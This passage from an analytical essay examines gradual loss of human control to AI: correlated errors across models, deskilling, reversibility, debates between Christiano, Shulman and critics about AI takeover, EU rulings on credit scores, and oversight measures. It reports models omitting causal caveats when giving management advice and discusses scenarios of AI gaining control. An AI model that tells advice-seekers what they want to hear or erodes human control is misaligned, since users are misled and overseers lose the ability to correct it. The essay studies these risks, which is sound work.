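People do sometimes correct AI. Allegheny County's call screeners spotted many of the scores that were too low, and South Africa withdrew its entire draft policy. Such cases are compatible with the argument, because Christiano expects people to keep correcting failures for some time. The argument holds only if corrections fall behind as handovers multiply. Someone would have to count corrections and handovers over several years to know whether that is happening.

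### Institutions that share the same mistakes

If one housing office forgets about blocked flues, a neighbouring city that still inspects them can show it what it has missed. This safeguard weakens if both cities use the same model. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, which they called "algorithmic monoculture". They proved that firms can end up with worse hires overall when they all adopt one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the separate methods it replaced.

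As a simplified example, suppose three employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three will reject her 0.8 percent of the time. If they all switch to a model that wrongly rejects good applicants only 10 percent of the time, each makes half as many of these mistakes. But because the model gives all three the same answer, a good applicant now has a 10 percent chance of being rejected by all of them, more than twelve times as high as before.

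Different companies' language models also make many of the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If two models picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. In work on AI graders published the same year, Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

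An office that asks a second model to check the first could therefore get false reassurance. When both models are wrong, they will often agree, and a manager may treat the agreement as independent confirmation.

There are three reasons not to read too much into the 60 percent figure. Some questions have one especially tempting wrong answer, which people would also choose. Institutions copied each other long before AI, through consultants, professional training and model laws, so the figure should be compared with that earlier level of similarity. And models that give the same wrong answer on a test may not leave the same option out of a policy paper. Researchers could check this directly by asking several models and several groups of officials to list the options for the same problem, then counting the options that every model missed.

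The limited evidence on framing is mixed. Bertran and colleagues' AI analysts reached different conclusions from the same data, but in Zhang and Coston's health-care test, models from two companies nearly always made the same mistake without guidance. Models may therefore reach very different conclusions while all leaving out the same questions.

Shared errors matter most in the more sudden failure Christiano describes. A city can cope when one automated service breaks down, because the others still work. But if the same shock pushes all of them outside the conditions they were trained for, they may fail together, with each failure making conditions more unfamiliar for the rest. On the other hand, if someone finds a flaw in a shared model, its developers can fix it once for everybody.

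### Skills, records and the ability to go back

A society could survive many bad handovers to AI if it could reverse them. Boudreaux told RAND that it might not be able to, because people may no longer have the skills to take over again, and removing AI from every procedure that depends on it would be costly and complicated. If AI systems were in control by then, they would also have to decide to hand power back.

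The best-known evidence on whether using AI weakens people's skills is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies in Poland, which are examinations for growths that can turn into cancer. Before their clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, they found one in 22.4 percent. The study was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. If AI was responsible, skilled doctors became worse at finding these growths within months.

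The argument concerns a deeper loss than that of the Polish doctors, who still knew what they were looking for. The housing inspector who joined in the second year, for example, never learned that the office used to ask about danger. Kentucky's judges were able to drift back to their earlier habits after the 2011 law because they had set bail before it. No study has followed an institution until everyone who remembered the old way of working had left.

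Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, offer a useful way to locate such a loss. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It has four requirements:

- People must be able to set goals and change them.
- They need a working control loop, which means sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on it.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
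- The parts of the organisation must pursue goals that fit together.

The housing office is failing to detect hazards because its form has no box for suspected ones. The inspectors still know how to examine a flue, and the city can still order repairs, so restoring the box would bring back most of the office's control. That would be much easier than retraining a profession. If the city had dismissed its inspectors and relied on complaints alone, it would also have lost the ability to act.

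Institutions can also deliberately maintain a skill, as airlines do by having pilots practise flying by hand. Archives preserve old checklists, and an AI system could help a new inspector learn from them. Skills and records do not have to decay, but keeping them costs money that a manager could save this year by letting them go.

### What would make the loss vast and permanent

Many people have little influence over the systems that govern them but have not lost it permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses two quantities to distinguish current influence from permanent loss. H runs from 0 to 1 and describes how much influence people have at a given time. Q is the estimated conditional probability that they keep meaningful influence or regain it, so the probability of permanent loss is 1 − Q. Dependence on AI, temporary delegation or a passing loss of control would not count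 as permanent loss.

The influence people have over decisions now doesn't always match their ability to regain it later. Suppose a council lets software decide all its benefit claims for two years but keeps its trained staff, its records and the right to cancel. People have little influence over claims for now, but they will probably be able to regain it. Another council has an official sign every decision but has lost everyone who could judge a claim without the software. A visitor might think people had more influence there, but they would find it harder to take over again.

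Moon and Boudreaux formalize the end state as one in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This is a useful warning about concentrated power, but a human dictator would also satisfy the definition. Calling it human disempowerment would require showing that AI systems made up the coalition or controlled which options it could consider. Defining the end state also doesn't show that it is likely.

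Chin and colleagues emphasise that control also exists at different levels. Inspectors may lose control over which buildings they visit while the city keeps control over whether to use the list. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without AI gaining it, because disruption alone can stop them from achieving their goals. Nearly all the evidence about AI outputs concerns the lower levels, such as a bail decision, a care note or the choice of a statistical measure. A catastrophe would require people in most of the world to lose control of elections, courts and budgets, through which they decide what institutions are for.

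Defenders of the argument usually rely on competition to make that step. In a comment on *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI*, a post that questions his scenario, Christiano argues that organisations with easily measured goals tend to outcompete others. In his original post describing the scenario, he says that some countries may restrict AI but will quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

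Competition can also punish those who optimize for a bad proxy. A landlord whose buildings burn will lose his insurance even if he satisfies the complaint model, and a company that cheats its customers may lose them to a rival. Competition works best when people can see the result and go elsewhere. A tenant who fears eviction or a defendant awaiting bail cannot choose another institution, so competition gives little protection in many cases where public bodies use AI outputs.

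### Whether society would let it happen

Jedlička criticizes the idea of a gradual slide more directly. Besides Kulveit and colleagues' paper, he examines a 2025 scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights accumulate until society collapses. He thinks both scenarios treat technology as the main force in history and people as passively shaped by it. Both include feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it, and in both, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition.

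Jedlička argues that people have usually had more say over technology than that. In a metaphor he borrows from the historian Alex Roland, technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Their decision depends on what they believe about AI as well as on what it does, much as a false rumour can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers withdraw their money. He expects some people to become attached to AI systems and others to resist them because they feel pushed. He also expects movements to form for and against AI, and countries to adopt it at different speeds. The mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social rupture, which he calls a "social singularity", before such AI exists.

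Some opposition of the kind he describes already exists. Oregon and Illinois stopped using their child-welfare tools, and two counties sued the US health department over its grant rules. Different speeds of adoption would also weaken the effects of monoculture, because other countries could compare themselves with one that kept its human inspectors.

But the future Jedlička describes is less predictable without necessarily being safer. His list of social mechanisms includes lock-in, which would help a bad arrangement survive, and he expects that social conflict over AI could be among the most serious disruptions. Christiano's scenario also includes opposition, both from populist reform movements that mostly have the wrong targets and from states that slow AI down. Jedlička and Christiano disagree about whether opposition would work.

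Agenda control may be unusually hard to oppose, because few people will campaign for an option they have never heard of, whereas a false reference or a wrongful arrest gives them something to protest about. Even so, some people will still know what the software leaves out. The family living with the blocked flue knows about it, but the outcome depends on whether anyone at the housing office has to listen to them.

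Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object on different grounds in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity, whose benefits took decades to arrive because factories had to reorganise around it. They expect AI to spread only as fast as organisations can change, and more slowly where errors are dangerous. People would stay in charge, and a growing share of their work would be directing and supervising AI. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about harms such as inequality and concentrated power than about AI escaping human control.

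If change is slow, institutions will have time to notice problems and fix them. But the loop could still occur, because it doesn't require advanced AI. Kentucky's checklist had twelve questions and still changed which defendants judges released. A society in which people mostly supervise AI would also depend heavily on how well they supervise it. A supervisor who skims a care note for two minutes may be only formally in charge.

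A third objection comes from Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, who argues in the comments on Christiano's post that a partial loss of human control would not last. He thinks that if AI systems were fairly well aligned, people would immediately use them to build better ones and to undo damage such as manipulation by social media. If people had already lost the power to do this, they would go on to lose nearly all control, including control over armed force. He can also imagine an enormous but not universal loss, in which AI takes over the United States and China while people in Japan keep control of their country.

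Earlier in the same exchange, Christiano had said his median expectation was that people would align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe, and that the period he had described might be brief. He had focused on it because it included the last moments when people could still have acted. A brief period makes Shulman's objection less damaging to the scenario, but it also fits less well with the other premises, because staff turnover and forgotten skills take years to change an institution. If the decisive period lasts only a year or so, the danger comes mostly from AI's capabilities, and the slow effects of scores and summaries matter only if they have already weakened people's ability to respond.

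Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, found Kulveit and colleagues' paper excellent. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he writes that he knows of no good proposed solution and that every known option seems horrible. He was considering the whole problem, including an economy and a state that no longer need people. The part that operates through decision files is more tractable because it can be stopped without solving the rest. A council interrupts the process locally if it asks residents for options before consulting the software, or keeps a few inspectors who choose their own buildings. Neither side has tested whether enough institutions would pay for this while their competitors did not.

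## Laws and working methods meant to keep people asking their own questions

A law can require every competitor to adopt the same safeguard, so that none is at a disadvantage for doing so. The European Union has two such laws for decisions that use AI outputs: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act, whose duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Institutions can also change how their staff work with AI outputs, and researchers have tested a few ways to do this.

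### When a credit score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, scores how likely people are to pay what they owe and supplies the scores to lenders and landlords. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what it knew about her and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

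OQ's complaint reached the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR. With some exceptions, the article protects people from decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number, so it had made no decision to challenge.

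The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases". SCHUFA, the company that produces the scores, may then do so only if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The safeguards include the right to have a human intervene, to give one's own view and to contest the decision.

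The CJEU was worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The judgment closes the gap by placing responsibility with SCHUFA. SCHUFA chose the inputs and weights and can change them, while a loan officer can only follow the score or ignore it.

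Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the holding rests on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score could count as a decision at a bank that rejects everyone below 90 percent, but only as information at a bank that interviews every applicant. This gives companies a reason to show that people are involved. In its *IT Data Protection Update Germany*, the law firm Reed Smith advises them to ensure that scores "demonstrably serve as only one factor among several". A bank could do that by weighing other evidence, but it could also do it by adding paperwork that no one considers when deciding.

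### Later rulings

The CJEU confirmed its position in 2025, in a case about a mobile phone company and the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (*Explaining Credit Scores*). Agencies must explain their scoring so that people can understand which of their data was used and how (heise online's *ECJ*). The Wiesbaden court later found that SCHUFA had failed to explain a consumer's score of 85.96 percent (PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*). In Austria, the data-protection authority barred the agency KSV1870 from scoring one complainant for automated decisions without consent (datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*).

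German appeal courts disagreed about how broadly the judgment applied. The Dresden court ordered SCHUFA to tell four people how it had weighted its criteria. The Stuttgart court refused a similar request because the other party to the contract makes the actual decision. The Munich court, in its *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* (2025), wanted claimants to show that a decision in their own case had rested solely or mainly on the score.

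On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside the Dresden rulings where they had gone against SCHUFA, because the Dresden court had not checked whether the score had significantly harmed the four claimants. The Federal Court also made harm much easier to prove. If SCHUFA sends a company someone's score and the company turns that person down soon afterwards, courts will presume that the score was decisive, according to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). A court has to decide who loses even when nobody knows why the company refused, and a rejected applicant cannot look inside a bank's files. A researcher would not accept the timing as evidence that the company deferred to the score, since it might have refused anyway.

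*Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, an analysis on the German site netzpolitik.org, welcomes the presumption but objects that people get a full explanation only after they have lost a loan or a flat. A German law taking effect on 20 November 2026 should help, because it requires SCHUFA to explain its methods whether or not the score has done harm (Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026)).

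Even a full explanation covers only how the agency calculated the score. A tenant who learns that an old phone bill counted against her still has to persuade the landlord to ask about her ten years of paid rent.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act classes systems for credit scoring, hiring and allocating public benefits, among others, as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Article 26 requires institutions that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

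Making people aware of the risks may not help much. Doctors in Pakistan still followed planted errors after 20 hours of training on AI, and warnings did not stop a biased writing assistant from shifting people's opinions.

Nobody can yet measure what Article 14 achieves. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

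Under Article 6, a system that only does preparatory work for a high-risk decision can be exempt from these duties if it poses no significant risk and does not profile people. The CJEU refused to treat SCHUFA's scores as mere preparation, but a tool that drafts a list of options for a benefits policy might well qualify.

### Whether human oversight works

Ben Green, who also co-wrote the bail and loan experiment, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. He found that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies expect of them, and that the promise of checking makes it easier for governments to adopt bad systems.

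As evidence of the first flaw, Green cites studies in which people overrode good advice and followed bad advice. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. Explanations can make this worse, because people may trust a wrong recommendation more when it comes with one.

A 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court illustrates the second flaw. The court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, and it upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, since it can improve sentences only by changing some of them. If the court did not trust COMPAS, it should have examined COMPAS instead of relying on judges to correct it.

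Oversight rules also affect who gets blamed. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators and the technology companies blamed the system's operators. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use a system that was usually wrong.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, respond to such doubts by matching oversight to risk. A person would review individual outputs where mistakes could do serious harm, and elsewhere would only monitor the system. This would save attention for the cases that need it, but it doesn't resolve Green's main doubt about whether the reviewer would catch the mistakes.

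Allegheny County's call screeners, who caught many wrong scores, are a better answer to Green, who mentions them but gives more weight to studies that found the opposite. The screeners could check a score against the call and the family's history, while a reviewer who sees only the output and an explanation of it has much less to check it against. Green accepts that better training and design might improve oversight, but says how much is an open empirical question.

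Green would make agencies justify a system before they use it. An agency would explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and show through experiments, first with laypeople and then with staff like its own, that people can oversee it. The public would then have to approve. In the hypothetical housing office, someone would have had to defend using complaints as a measure of danger before the first list went out. The procedure would delay useful tools as well as bad ones, and it remains a proposal.

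### Deciding before seeing the output

Staff can write down their own judgment before they see the machine's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two related methods with 199 people who chose lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals. Some participants decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation from the start. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the versions that worked best, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. An office that asks staff to answer first will therefore probably get complaints, and some staff may fill in that answer carelessly.

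Answering before seeing the AI's output does not fully protect people from its influence. Analysts in Anthropic's trial often dropped a stated preference when the agent argued against it, and people in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment picked up the network's bias even though they always answered first. But when people write down their first answers, the institution has a record of how often the output changes their minds.

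What staff write down also matters. A housing inspector who estimates each building's complaint risk before opening the list may judge that risk more independently, but she is still answering the question the list was built to answer. She would do better to write down which buildings worry her and why.

Everyone should have to do the extra work, including people who agree with the output. Green suggests studying rules that require a supervisor to approve overrides, as Allegheny County's do. Such rules may make people think harder, but they may also discourage disagreement, as the extra step did in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

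### Asking a language model to reconsider

A model's answer also depends on what people ask it. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested whether four leading models would warn that a correlation does not prove a cause. In one of six scenarios, companies that used AI had 15 percent lower labour costs on average. Larger companies might be more likely both to adopt AI and to have lower costs, so AI may not be the reason for the lower costs.

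Each model received every scenario ten times as an academic question and ten times as a request for management advice. An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as another possible cause.

| Model | Cautious, academic question | Cautious, request for advice | Cautious after a request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
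| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

The last column comes from a second round of requests for advice, each followed by the message "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

In the first round, 34 of the 35 cautious answers to requests for advice came from a single scenario, where the request was "How should we judge this?" The requests in the other five scenarios were mostly for help proposing or explaining a plan, and they produced one cautious answer in 200. A manager who asks how to present a plan is no longer asking whether it will work, and the models seldom raised that question. But Okumura noticed this pattern only afterwards, and one scenario is not enough to tell whether the request's wording or its subject led to the caution.

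The main comparison has a similar weakness because the academic version also told the models to think about causal relationships, and that instruction may explain the difference better than the academic setting does. All the prompts were in Japanese and about AI in business. Claude Opus 4.7 graded every answer, including its own, although Okumura agreed with 90 percent of its grades in a blind check of 50.

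Asking a model to reconsider takes one message. But the user first has to suspect a problem with causes, much as someone had to tell Zhang and Coston's models about past decisions. An office could send the message automatically with every request for advice. No managers took part in the study, so it can't show whether they would act on the warnings.

### Showing several framings

People might also keep a question open if they saw a problem framed in more than one way. The housing office could print three short lists each morning, one of buildings likely to draw complaints, one of buildings with old heating systems, and one of buildings nobody has visited in five years. The inspectors would then have to discuss which list mattered most that day.

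The evidence for this is indirect. Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (*Who Does What?*, 2026) reviewed 113 papers and found 17 kinds of role that people give language models in decisions. They also tried different roles on real clinical cases and found that the choice of role could change the model's output and the resulting decision. This is a reason to try more than one role, but it does not show that people decide better when they see several. Some chat services already offer modes such as "Critique" and "Debate", generally without evaluating how these affect users.

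Reading three framings takes longer than reading one, and busy staff may pick the first. If one model writes all three, the framings may all leave out the same thing.

### Measuring who can still decide

RAND's Moon and Boudreaux propose measures that apply to whole institutions. They point out that current AI evaluations test capabilities, safety and alignment, but not how a system affects people's role in decisions. They want new tests of who can determine an outcome and who controls the agenda. Organisations would track the results over years, because each change may not look alarming on its own.

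They also suggest minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. The AI Act contains a small version of this, requiring at least two people to separately confirm a match from certain remote biometric systems before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. A minimum number of people is easy to audit but doesn't address agenda control.

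Their last proposal is to test whether an organisation could return to human decision-making. The study of Polish doctors who did colonoscopies without AI after getting used to it was close to such a test for individuals. The housing office could switch off its list for one week a year and let inspectors choose the buildings. Some complaints would go unanswered that week, but the office would learn whether its staff could still find hazards and would gain records from buildings the model never selects.

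### Steps that remain open

The table matches each measure to the steps of the loop it could interrupt.

| Measure | Step | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 after the SCHUFA judgment | Entry, where the user defers to the score | Courts and regulators have applied it to individual cases |
| Article 14 | Deference | High-risk duties have not started |
| Written justification and public approval | Entry and change of question | Proposal |
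| Deciding before seeing the output | Deference | Less overreliance in a laboratory experiment |
| Asking a model to reconsider causes | Change of question | Tested on models, but not on the people who use them |
| Several framings | Change of question | Benefit to decision-makers untested |
| Minimum human participation | Deference, in part | Proposal, apart from narrow rules such as the one for biometric matches |
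| Tracking who can determine outcomes | Deference and change of question | Proposal |
| Testing a return to human decisions | Change of question, by making it reversible | Proposal |

Disclosure duties for contractors also act at entry, and replacing a target variable changes the question directly.

None of these measures deals directly with adaptation. A council can still use the time a note-taking tool saves to give social workers more cases, which leaves them less time to check the notes. Article 26's requirement of "necessary support" comes closest, and regulators could read it to include enough time for checking. They would also need to examine performance targets like the housing office's, which discourage inspectors from leaving the list.

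Lawmakers have given only slightly more attention to AI outputs that are reused as inputs. Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to limit the risk that biased outputs will influence the systems' later inputs. This covers a policing model that updates itself on the arrests it prompted, but it doesn't obviously cover a care note drafted by one company's AI scribe and used years later to train another company's risk score.
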